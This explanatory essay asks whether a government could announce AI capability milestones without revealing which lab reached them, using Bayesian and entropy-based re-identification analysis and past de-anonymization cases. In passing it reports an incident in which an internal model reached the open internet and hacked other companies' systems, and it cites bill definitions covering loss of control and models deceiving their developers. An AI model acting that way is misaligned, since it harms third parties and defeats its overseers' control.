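# Can a government publish AI capability milestones without revealing which lab reached them?

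## The proposal, the labs and the terms needed to judge it

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Its strongest models usually run inside the company for a while before outsiders can use them, so the public learns late what AI can do. Some policy proposals would have a government office announce when a lab reaches a capability milestone. A milestone is a defined ability, such as automating most AI research work, that a model either has or lacks when tested. This office, called the publishing body, would receive the lab's report and issue a notice, a public statement that does not name the lab.

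Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball briefly outlined the idea in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project. Ball was then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center. They had disagreed about SB 1047, the California AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed that September, and the article sets out what they could agree on. They proposed that the public should learn when a lab first observes that it has reached a "novel and major capability", as measured by the lab's own safety plan. The lab would disclose that it had reached the capability, but not how. If the disclosure went through the federal AI Safety Institute, the institute could keep the lab anonymous.

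They wrote nothing else about anonymity. A government go-between makes it an option, but they did not discuss whether outsiders could still identify the lab. They also left open whether a law should require the reports or companies should volunteer them.

A safety plan is the document in which a lab lists dangerous levels of capability and the precautions each one requires. Every lab writes its own, so two labs could reach the same ability while only one of them had anything to report. "Novel" could mean new to the world, in which case only the leading lab ever triggers a notice. It could also mean new to the lab, but then the public hears of the same milestone several times, and slower labs are also possible sources of each notice.

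The case for telling the public rests on democratic deliberation. Ball and Kokotajlo observe that the leading companies say democracies should set AI policy but rarely publish their research, so voters and even many experts do not know what they would be regulating. The result could be ill-informed laws, or no law where some response was warranted. In the worst case, only company staff and a few senior officials would know of a world-changing system, a concentration of power that Ball and Kokotajlo call inconsistent with a republican form of government. An anonymous notice addresses that last worry fairly well, because the public would learn that the system exists even without learning who built it. It helps lawmakers less, because a committee that wants to ask about safeguards needs to know which company to summon.

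The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department of Commerce and is the U.S. body most likely to publish the milestones. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had advanced a bill that would establish the office in law.

### Why a lab would want its name withheld

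*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for anonymized reporting. Kolt and colleagues wanted labs to send safety information to government, other developers and independent experts. They would remove the lab's name from potentially damaging reports, because a lab that expects embarrassment will withhold information. A summary by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), published under the same title, describes the aim as information that nobody could attribute to a particular developer. Kolt and colleagues thought anonymity suited reports to developers and experts better than reports to government, presumably because an agency that has to act on a report needs to know which lab to contact.

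However, only developers who contributed reports would receive any, and the experts had to show that they could keep information secure. A public notice goes to everyone, including people whose finances or mission give them a reason to identify the lab. The argument for anonymity also applies to public notices, but withholding the name may not give the lab the same protection.

Reputation is also a weaker reason to keep a lab anonymous after a milestone than after an accident. Labs willingly advertise new capabilities once they have a product to sell. But a lab may not want it known that it reached a dangerous capability early, before finishing its safeguards.

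Competition is a better reason for a lab to want its name withheld. Kolt and colleagues would send details of training runs and techniques only to government, but they would share evidence of dangerous capabilities with rivals, and they concede that the two categories overlap. Even knowing that something works is worth money. A company that learns that somebody has automated AI research knows that the goal is reachable, and if it also learns who did it, it knows whose papers to reread and whose staff to hire.

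A lab known to be ahead is also the obvious target for theft, because an intruder can copy the numerical weights that make up a trained model. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) were still recommending in August 2026 that federal agencies draw up consensus guidelines for protecting weights. They also describe political pressure that a lab might fear. If automated AI research starts to cause serious harm, they expect the public and its leaders to demand action, perhaps in a draconian form such as the proposed ban on AI data centers. A lab named in the notice would be the first target of those demands.

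Fist and colleagues nevertheless think the commercial and geopolitical worries are manageable. They argue that leading companies in the United States and China are probably already familiar with most general technical metrics, and that the public interest in what a particular company is doing to automate its research outweighs commercial sensitivity. They do not propose a legal requirement to publish this information, and they would withhold some specifics of cutting-edge breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. A milestone that is new to the world comes close to that exception, since disclosing that it was reached gives away some information, though far less than disclosing the method would.

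The labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2026), has a different complaint. It warns that overly broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from voluntarily sharing early-warning signals. Anonymity would reduce this risk a little, but a short, precise list of milestones would probably reduce it more.

### What US law and the pending bills require

No US law requires a lab to tell the public that it has reached a milestone. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues found minimal federal or state requirements to disclose AI capabilities publicly. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models in internal use, and California's law provides for an anonymized public report on safety incidents. Neither law requires disclosures specific to automated AI research, and neither would have required OpenAI to disclose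 a recent incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. The federal government came closest to requiring disclosure in 2024, when it used the Defense Production Act to collect information from developers privately and then proposed a standing reporting rule, which it never finalized.

Two bills in Congress would change the current situation. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the broader one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on July 23 with four cosponsors. As of September 9, LegiScan's legislative tracking record, *US HB9925* (2026), showed no action after the bill's referral to committee on July 23. A week later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill from the summer's committee work had reached the House floor.

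The FRONTIER Act sorts companies into tiers:

| Tier | Training compute | Gross revenue, past 36 months | AI development spending, past 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | more than 10²⁶ operations | no minimum | no minimum |
| Large frontier developer | same | above $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | same | above $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

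Developers in the large tier and above would have to register every year, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would publish a list of those that had registered. These developers would also send Commerce a confidential summary, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. All frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which means tampering with or theft of model weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control, or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A model that passes a capability threshold in a test without harming anyone or disobeying its developer would not count as an incident.

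Under the bill, the Under Secretary would give Congress and the President "anonymized and aggregated information" each year from 2028, but about critical safety incidents rather than capability milestones.

The nearest thing to a milestone trigger is a duty on outside assessors. Each very large developer would retain a licensed verification organization, which would have seven days to alert Commerce and the developer if new capabilities had overturned an earlier finding that risks were acceptable. The bill exempts the alert from freedom-of-information requests, but the regular assessments would be made public in redacted form with the lab's name on them. The sponsors' outline of the whole bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists no provision for milestone notices either. It names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the state laws the bill's preemption clause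 targets, so California's anonymized report might end if the bill is enacted.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) comes much closer to Ball and Kokotajlo on what a lab must report. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced it on June 25. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows a referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and no amendments as of July 20. Developers that the Commerce Department designates would have seven days to report incidents and certain dangerous capabilities. The list includes serious cyberattack abilities, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and evidence that a model, unprompted, can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research, where the developer has reason to expect serious implications for national security or public safety.

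That is effectively a capability milestone, though it isn't called one. The reports would stay inside government. The AI Incident Reporting Act exempts them from disclosure under federal, state and local records laws. The Secretary of Commerce would inform ten congressional leaders within 48 hours if a report describes an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of any supplemental report. Other agencies, including the intelligence services, could also see the material. The bill doesn't require Commerce to issue a public warning, even an anonymous one. But it lets the department use reports to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to public safety, and a government lawyer might stretch that to cover such a warning.

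Neither bill provides for publishing milestones, but together they contain most of the provisions needed to do it. One would require reports on research automation, and the other would create a public register of developers. Congress would have to add a clause on milestone notices, or CAISI would have to get the labs to agree to them.

### Which labs a notice could be about

The candidate set is the group of labs that an observer thinks a notice could be about. If an observer heard in December 2026 that "a US lab" had automated most AI research, their candidate set would probably contain Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Meta.

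Those five labs are not equally plausible. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, so if "novel" means new to the world, they are the serious candidates and the other two are unlikely. The list also changes over time. Ball and Kokotajlo named OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta in 2024. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) described the draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of and listed the labs facing audits as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, with xAI in place of Meta. Outsiders know too little about a secretive company such as Safe Superintelligence to say whether it belongs on the list.

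The publishing body's jurisdiction affects which labs a notice could be about more than anything else does, because its notices can only cover labs that report to it.

| Publishing body | Labs that would report to it | Likely candidates |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, by voluntary agreement | those that agree to take part | the five US labs above, minus any that decline |
| Commerce, under a law with the FRONTIER Act's large tier | developers above the thresholds | the same five, plus companies such as Microsoft and Amazon if they pass the compute threshold |
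| A British body with power only over labs based in Britain | British labs | Google DeepMind |
| An EU body with power over models on the EU market | any provider selling there | the US labs, France's Mistral, some Chinese labs |
| A Chinese ministry | Chinese labs | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and their domestic competitors |

Anonymity fails most clearly in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and no other lab based in Britain is near the frontier, so a notice that omitted its name would still identify it. Many of the labs in the EU row, which looks the safest, add little anonymity. The best Chinese models trail the leaders by some months, so few observers would credit a Chinese lab or Mistral with a world first. The FRONTIER Act might also apply to Chinese developers on paper, because it covers any entity operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", but it is unclear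 whether they would report to Washington.

A public register would give every observer the same official list of labs. That list might be longer than the one most people would come up with themselves, which would make a lab slightly harder to identify. But the register would also remove uncertainty that now protects labs, by confirming which ones are on it and, over time, when new ones joined. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, praised the bill for covering only a "handful of companies", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That small number is an advantage for a regulator but the central difficulty for a publishing body that has promised anonymity.

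### Who is trying to work out the name

Observers narrow the candidate set with side information, which is anything from outside the notice that helps identify the lab. Public forecasts are an example. Fist and colleagues record that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company aims for a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. If a notice about automated research came out that month, many readers would immediately think of OpenAI.

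Some readers have more side information than others, so a promise of anonymity means little until the publishing body has decided which readers should be unable to identify the lab.

The general public knows product names and headlines. Most people would not try to identify the lab, and those who did would mostly guess the company whose chatbot they use. The lab is therefore more likely to stay anonymous to the public than to any other audience, and the public's opinion matters for its reputation.

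Journalists and investors actively try to identify the lab. They have sources among the staff, and they follow hiring, financial filings, data center construction and release dates. The lab stays anonymous to casual readers only until one of them publishes a convincing name. Political pressure would usually follow from that publication.

Each rival lab knows whether it sent in the report itself, an advantage that no publishing body can remove. If there are five candidates, a rival that did not send in the report has only four to consider, or two if only three labs, including itself, were ever serious candidates. Its researchers also know how hard the milestone is and what their competitors were attempting a year ago, and they often know people who work at those labs.

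Foreign governments can also use espionage to identify the lab, and some may know which one it is before the publishing body does. They also need the name less, because an intelligence service that wants the weights can target three labs at once, and the notice has confirmed that one of them has something worth stealing. Withholding the name makes the theft somewhat harder, but I would not expect it to deter a capable state.

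Re-identification means working out who an anonymized statement or record is about. For example, if a notice describes a milestone in words that appear in only one lab's published safety plan, a reporter could re-identify the lab by searching the plans for those words.

Attribute disclosure means learning a fact about a lab without singling it out. If Commerce announces that five registered developers have reached a milestone, and its register lists only five, everyone knows that each of them has reached it. A weaker form can occur even when the notice doesn't cover every registered developer. Suppose a notice leaves three candidates, and all three run their strongest models internally before release. Readers can then conclude that one of the three is probably already using a model with the new ability, though they can't tell which.

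## Estimating how likely outsiders are to name the lab

Before it issues a notice, a publishing body can do the calculation that a well-informed reader will do afterwards. The calculation has four steps:

1. List every lab the reader might think of, plus an entry for "some other lab". A candidate that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so an incomplete list makes the remaining labs look more suspect than they are.
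2. Give each candidate a prior probability. This is the chance that it is the lab, for someone who knows which milestone the notice concerns but has not yet considered the date or the details.
3. Update those probabilities on what the notice and its date reveal.
4. Measure how much uncertainty remains, separately for each kind of reader.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. For lab i and evidence E:

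P(i | E) = P(i) × P(E | i) ÷ Σⱼ [P(j) × P(E | j)]

P(i) is the prior, and P(E | i) is the likelihood, meaning how probable the evidence would be if lab i were the source. The reader multiplies each lab's prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so the results total 100 percent.

Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. A March date helps a reader identify the lab only if a notice in March was more probable for some labs than for others. The publishing body therefore wants every detail of the notice, including its date and wording, to be equally likely whichever lab reported the milestone.

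The likelihoods from independent clues multiply, so a few weak clues can together be strong evidence. Two newspapers that quote the same former employee provide only one clue, and a reader who counts it twice will be overconfident.

### Measuring the uncertainty that remains

Counting the labs that outsiders can't rule out is a misleading measure of how likely they are to name the right one. Serjantov and Danezis explained the problem with this kind of count in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity* (2002), a study of anonymous email. Such email passes through servers called mixes, which collect messages and forward them in random order. Researchers had been measuring a sender's anonymity by counting everyone who might have sent a given message.

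The number of labs that could have reached a milestone is a poor measure of how uncertain outsiders are about which one did. Adding Mistral to a list of three leading US labs hardly increases that uncertainty, because Mistral is a much less likely candidate. The same problem arises with mixes, which are servers that hide who sent each message. One type holds some messages back in each round, so a message leaving today always has a tiny chance of having arrived long ago. The list of possible senders therefore includes everyone who has ever used the server and grows without limit, even though the real sender is nearly always someone recent.

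Serjantov and Danezis proposed using entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that an observer assigns to candidate i after seeing the evidence. The result is in bits, and they interpret it as the further information the observer needs to identify the sender with certainty. It is zero when one candidate has a probability of 100 percent and reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when all N candidates are equally likely.

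Serjantov and Danezis call the entropy itself the "effective size" of the group, but most people find a value such as 1.7 bits hard to interpret. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of candidates, which is how many equally likely labs would leave an observer just as uncertain. One bit corresponds to two equally likely labs, and two bits to four.

In the same year, Díaz, Seys and colleagues (2002) independently arrived at a similar measure in *Towards measuring anonymity*. They divide the entropy by its maximum to get a "degree of anonymity" between 0 and 1. They suggest a minimum of roughly 0.8, which for two candidates means odds of 75 to 25, but warn that nobody could set a firm minimum without much more testing. The ratio suits large email systems better than small groups of labs, because two labs at 50 percent each score a perfect 1. Díaz and colleagues also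 stress that any score applies only to a specific attacker with specific knowledge, which is why step 4 treats each kind of reader separately.

### An invented example with four labs

In an invented example, labs A, B, C and D have prior probabilities of 45, 30, 20 and 5 percent. The entropy is 1.72 bits, equivalent to 3.3 equally likely candidates. A's lead and D's small chance therefore reduce the effective number of candidates by less than one from the original four.

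The notice then comes out in a month that fits A better than the other labs. Perhaps outsiders know that A finished a large training run in the spring and would have been testing the model about now. A reader puts the chance of a notice this month at 30 percent if A reached the milestone and 10 percent if any other lab did, so the date is three times as likely if it was A.

| | Prior | Likelihood of the date (relative) | Prior × likelihood | Public's odds after the notice | Lab B's odds after the notice |
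|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 45% | 3 | 135 | 71% | 84% |
| Lab B | 30% | 1 | 30 | 16% | 0% |
| Lab C | 20% | 1 | 20 | 11% | 13% |
| Lab D | 5% | 1 | 5 | 3% | 3% |
| Effective number of candidates | 3.3 | | | 2.4 | 1.7 |

After a single clue of ordinary strength, lab A has gone from probably not being the source to probably being it. On Díaz and colleagues' scale, the score falls from 0.86 to 0.63, well below their suggested minimum. If a second, independent clue were twice as likely with A as the source as with another lab, the probability the public assigns to A would rise to 83 percent.

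A weakness of the measure is that an effective number of 2.4 may still sound tolerable. *Measuring Anonymity Revisited*, by Tóth, Hornák and Vajda, compares a message with 20 equally likely senders to a message with 101 possible senders, where one has a 50 percent chance and the other hundred have 0.5 percent each. The entropy is the same in both cases, but an attacker who names the most likely sender is right 5 percent of the time in the first and 50 percent of the time in the second.

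The same thing happens with four labs. If one has a 60 percent chance of being the lab that reached the milestone and the other three have about 13 percent each, there are 3.0 effective candidates, the same as with three equally likely labs. But a reader who names the most likely lab will be right 60 percent of the time rather than 33 percent.

Tóth and colleagues would set a limit on the largest single probability instead. They prove that this also guarantees a minimum entropy. For example, if no candidate's probability exceeds 50 percent, there are at least two effective candidates. A minimum entropy does not similarly limit the largest probability, because entropy can be arbitrarily high even when one candidate has a 50 percent probability. A publishing body should calculate both figures but base its decision on the largest probability.

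In the invented example, Lab A starts at 45 percent, so it passes 50 percent once the date and wording together favor it by a factor of 1.22. Few real notices would reveal little enough to stay below that factor.

If the true source is C, readers won't know that and will still put A at 71 percent. A, which reported nothing, would then face the reporters, thieves and political demands that anonymity was meant to keep away from C.

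### What rival labs can work out

A rival can rule itself out, so when B receives the notice, it sets its own probability to zero and divides the remainder among the other labs, which puts A at 84 percent. Even without the date, B would put A at 64 percent because it knows it is not the source.

The closest competitor gains the most from this. After the notice, C would put the probability that A is the source at 79 percent. D would put it at 73 percent, barely more than the public does, because D was never a serious candidate and ruling it out changes little. If A is not the source, it is the least certain of the four labs, because it can ignore the clue from the date. It would put the probability that B is the source at 55 percent.

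A rival lab that is one of the candidates can rule itself out, so if there are two candidates, it knows which lab reached the milestone. Its chance of naming the right lab is 50 percent with three equally likely candidates and 33 percent with four.

Labs could also share what they know. If B and C each knew that the other was not the source, they would assign A a probability of 96 percent. Díaz and colleagues likewise remove senders under the attacker's control from the group before measuring anonymity, and when the attacker controls everyone but the true sender, the degree of anonymity is zero. Rival labs are unlikely to pool such information formally, but they share investors and their staff change employers, so B could learn from one conversation with somebody at C that C was not the source.

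### Where the prior odds come from

No public source shows which lab has reached a given milestone internally, so readers base their priors on indirect evidence, some of which distinguishes the labs much better than the rest.

#### Benchmark rankings

Most people would begin with a ranking of current models. One is the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, compiles from several benchmarks. Anthropic led when the index's fifth version launched on October 27 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Souissi's *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (2026) reported that Google led both this index and a ranking based on human preferences in the first week of November. Anthropic was first again by November 17, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

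| Best model's score in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 27 | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| November 1–7 | 59 | 57 | 60 |
| November 17 | 65 | 62 | 60 |

The lead changed hands twice in three weeks, and Google's jump is the more important lesson for a publishing body. On October 27, a reader would have ranked Google a distant third, although the model that would lead the index within days must already have existed inside the company. A notice would be about that kind of unreleased model, which a ranking of public models leaves out until it is too late to help.

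A longer history doesn't solve this problem. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks capability on its own index, and its data list 13 record-setting "reasoning" models from September 2024 to June 2026. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one. Between the first of those records and Anthropic's in June 2026, OpenAI held the lead on 596 of 635 days. A prior based on that history would have given OpenAI a probability of about 94 percent, but it would have been a poor guide to the following autumn.

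Google again shows how quickly such a prior goes out of date. Its best model released through July 2026 scored 154.6, level with Meta and xAI and below the Chinese lab Moonshot. The record was 162.5, so at the index's usual rate of 14 points a year, Google looked about seven months behind. But by early November it was leading the Artificial Analysis index.

The top scores barely distinguish the labs. In Epoch AI's data through July, the four best models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, scored within 1.5 points of each other, with error ranges about six points wide.

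The order also depends on what the benchmark covers. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 26, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first, although it describes the model as bad at software engineering. GDPx has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so it is arguably more relevant than a general index to a notice about automated research.

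METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures how long a task a model can complete, in human working time, which is even closer to a research milestone. But METR warns readers not to treat its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as a complete record of the most capable models. In spring 2026 it lacked figures for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

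Rankings can therefore justify giving Meta and xAI a probability of a few percent each. They give little reason to consider any of the three leaders more than about twice as likely as another.

#### Release calendars

If a notice comes out shortly before a major release, readers may connect the two. In 2026 this clue was weaker than it sounds, because the releases were so close together. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI set capability records on February 5, March 5 and April 23 and released GPT-5.6 on July 9. Anthropic released new versions of its top models on February 5, April 16, May 28, June 9 and July 24. Almost any date in those months was within a few weeks of a release from each company, and on February 5 they released on the same day.

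Breaks in the pattern reveal more. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists an Ars Technica story from November about Anthropic delaying the training of its next model over safety and self-improvement concerns. If a notice about automated AI research had followed within days, many readers would have concluded that Anthropic had paused because it had reached that milestone. The factor of three in the invented example would be a cautious estimate for a clue like that. A notice several months later would point slightly away from Anthropic, since a lab that has paused is a little less likely to reach the next milestone first.

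#### The labs' own risk reports

For a milestone about automated research, the published assessments of Anthropic distinguish the labs better than any ranking does. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report Anthropic issued in August 2026, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the Commerce Department had announced in September that an unnamed lab had crossed such a threshold, METR's review in November would have made Anthropic the clear first guess.

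METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the same day. A small team spent 11 weeks on it, examined internal performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models.

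Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. These redactions protect the methods but don't help keep a lab anonymous, because METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and those are all a reader needs to identify the lab.

This kind of evidence partly reflects how much a company publishes. To correct for that, a reader would have to ask how likely a competitor would be to show the same signs if METR had spent 11 weeks there. Most readers won't, so they will suspect the most open lab by default after every notice. That penalizes openness, and a body that issues several notices could discourage the disclosures that regulators most want.

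When a lab reports that it has not reached a threshold, the odds that it is the unnamed lab should go down, but not to zero, because the evidence behind the report may be weak. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate because the staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that emerged after the model's release.

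#### Compute estimates

Outsiders can estimate a company's computing power from chip purchases, electricity contracts and satellite pictures of its data centers. These estimates would rule out a small startup, but all five US candidates can pay for training at the frontier. The estimates also predict results poorly. Meta and xAI run some of the world's largest training clusters, yet their best models through July were still eight or nine points below the record on Epoch AI's index. At Anthropic, according to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Compute is the weakest of these sources for telling the leaders apart.

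#### Prediction markets

Prediction markets are convenient because they already give probabilities. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported that in mid-October, Polymarket traders gave Google a 70 percent chance of having the best AI model at the end of the month. Anthropic had 23 percent, Meta 3.5 percent and OpenAI less than 1 percent. These odds amount to slightly more than two effective candidates and separate the labs more sharply than any benchmark does.

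Using those odds for a capability milestone would be a serious mistake. Two weeks later, OpenAI was one point from the top of the Artificial Analysis index. The traders may have priced their contract well, but contracts of this kind settle on a particular leaderboard. Souissi found that OpenAI's models did better on standard tests than in human preference rankings, which probably explains most of the difference between the odds and the index.

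Forecasters can give very different odds on the same question. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from August, covered a contract on the exchange Kalshi about which company would lead a coding benchmark at the end of the year. Traders put Anthropic's chances near 60 percent. A panel of eight experts put them at 35 percent, just behind OpenAI's at 36.7, and gave a total of 9.5 percent to companies that had no contract on the exchange.

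#### Choosing a prior

Someone who combined all this in December 2026 would probably arrive at odds close to the invented ones, with a favorite at or somewhat below 50 percent, two other serious candidates, and a few percent for everyone else. Anthropic would be the favorite for a notice about automated research, because it leads the general index and METR has published so much about it. The order could easily change for a notice about another ability.

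Readers will start with different odds for each lab, so the publishing body should run the calculation with several priors and check whether its decision stays the same. In the four-lab example, a reader who starts with 25 percent for each lab assigns 50 percent to A after seeing the date, and a rival with the same prior assigns 60 percent. If even a flat prior gives results this high, there is no point in debating the exact odds, and the body has to change the date.

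### Asking outsiders to guess from a draft

The likelihoods in the calculation are guesses about how other people will reason. A publishing body can check them by showing outsiders a draft notice and asking which lab they think it is about.

AI reporters would be the most realistic guessers, but they are also the worst people to show a draft to. A reasonable substitute would be a panel of experienced forecasters, industry analysts and former lab employees, all bound to secrecy. The former employees matter most because their knowledge is closest to that of a rival lab.

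Any draft shown to the panel reveals early that a lab may have reached a milestone. The body can avoid this by testing templates with a range of invented dates before any lab has reported. If it must test later, it can mix the real draft with several false ones about other milestones.

The panel should give a probability for every candidate instead of a single name. If 30 forecasters all assign the odds from the start of the invented example and each has to name one lab, all 30 will pick Lab A. The test will then show a guess rate of 100 percent, although each forecaster is less than 50 percent confident in that answer.

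A second group should answer the same question without seeing the draft, knowing only which milestone the notice is about. The difference between the two groups' estimates shows how much the draft reveals. If the second group gives lab A a 45 percent chance and the draft's readers give it 71 percent, the body can change the wording or move the date. If the second group already gives a lab a 60 percent chance, no editing will help, and the body needs a different kind of disclosure.

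It would also make sense to give AI models the draft and a collection of recent news and ask them to name the lab, since reporters will do this on the day of publication. The body should run open-weight models on its own machines, because sending the draft to the best commercial model would mean sending it to one of the labs that might have reached the milestone.

A sensible limit is to stop publication if respondents give any one lab an average probability above 50 percent. Above that, a newspaper could accurately write that the lab is probably the one in question, which would harm the lab's reputation and security nearly as much as being named. This limit is stricter than Díaz and colleagues' rough minimum, which would allow one of two candidates to reach 75 percent. It also needs a margin for error. If 30 people's answers typically vary by 20 points, their average is uncertain by about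 7 points either way, so a draft that scores 45 percent has not clearly passed.

The average can also hide the few readers who can identify the lab. If most of the panel is unsure but two former employees independently put the right lab at 95 percent, the draft has failed, because one person who works out the name can tell everyone else. The body should ask those two how they worked it out.

The 50 percent limit on the average has to apply to whichever lab the panel suspects most, even when that lab is innocent. If the body stopped a draft only when the panel suspected the right lab, readers who knew that rule could use it to rule out labs. In the invented example, they would calculate 71 percent for A, see that the body had published anyway, and conclude that A was not the source. That would leave B at 55 percent, and the same reasoning would then rule out B. When the limit applies to the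 leading suspect, outsiders learn nothing from the fact that a draft passed, because they can do the same calculation themselves. This rule also protects an innocent lab from being blamed for another lab's milestone.

No such limit would work for rivals. Lab B put the probability that the lab was A at 64 percent before considering the date, so a 50 percent limit for rivals would have blocked every possible notice. When there are three or four serious candidates, the publishing body should tell the labs, before they send in any report, that it does not promise to keep them anonymous to their competitors.

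## What re-identification attacks mean for the wording of a notice

A publishing body controls the wording of a notice, but not what rival labs already know. People who have broken the anonymity of medical records, film ratings and AI models mostly used details that the publisher had thought harmless. Their methods show which details a notice has to leave out.

### Matching anonymous details to public records

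The classic method is linkage. An attacker takes an anonymous record, finds a public list of names with some of the same details, and looks for the one name that fits.

In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency gave researchers hospital data on state employees. It had removed the names but left in each patient's ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the Cambridge voter list for $20. The list included the same three details for 54,805 voters, along with their names and addresses (Sweeney, 2000, *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*).

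The best-known patient in the data was the state's governor, William Weld, who lived in Cambridge. Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, describes how quickly the details singled him out:

| Detail added | Voters who still fit | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54,805 | |
| Date of birth | 6 | 13.2 bits |
| Sex | 3 | 1 bit |
| ZIP code | 1 | 1.6 bits |

Weld's date of birth provided most of the information that identified him, and his sex provided very little. But four equally likely labs leave only 2 bits of uncertainty, so a detail that reveals as little as a person's sex would narrow the candidates to two, and a second such detail could identify the lab.

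Vaguer details protect people fairly well, but they would protect a lab less. Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together were probably unique for 87 percent of Americans. The share fell to 53 percent with the town in place of the ZIP code, and to 18 percent with the county. (Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* put the ZIP code figure at 63 percent using the 2000 census.) A county contains thousands of people, while the equivalent description for a lab, "a U.S. frontier lab", would fit only about five companies.

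Barth-Jones's (2012) objections to the Weld case make it more relevant to labs. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* points out that the voter list covered only about 55 percent of Cambridge's residents, so an unregistered man with the same birthday could have lived in the same ZIP code. Barth-Jones calculates that the list alone gave only a 62 percent chance that Weld was the sole match. News reports made the match certain. Weld had collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers had reported which hospital admitted him, one of the tests he had, his diagnosis and when he went home, all of which would also appear in his billing record.

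The press covers frontier labs closely, as it did Weld. The voter list used to identify Weld omitted some residents, which left some doubt about the match. A lab lacks that protection because the list of possible labs is short, public and nearly complete.

In the second classic case, the identifying details were much less obvious. In October 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the names and assured customers that they probably couldn't reliably find even their own records. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested what an attacker could do with a few of a subscriber's ratings and their rough dates. Their program scored every record by how well it fitted these details, giving obscure films more weight than popular ones. It reported a match only when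 the best record scored well above the second best.

Eight ratings were enough to single out 99 percent of records, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68 percent of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. These figures come from simulations that drew the attacker's knowledge from the data itself. When Narayanan and Shmatikov tried real outside information from a few dozen users of the film site IMDb, they found two very strong matches. The matches proved that the attack works, but they don't show how many subscribers were exposed in practice.

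The Netflix attacker began with about 19 bits of uncertainty. When two ratings failed to identify a subscriber, about 3 bits remained, equivalent to eight equally likely candidates. A frontier lab has less anonymity than that even before its notice is published.

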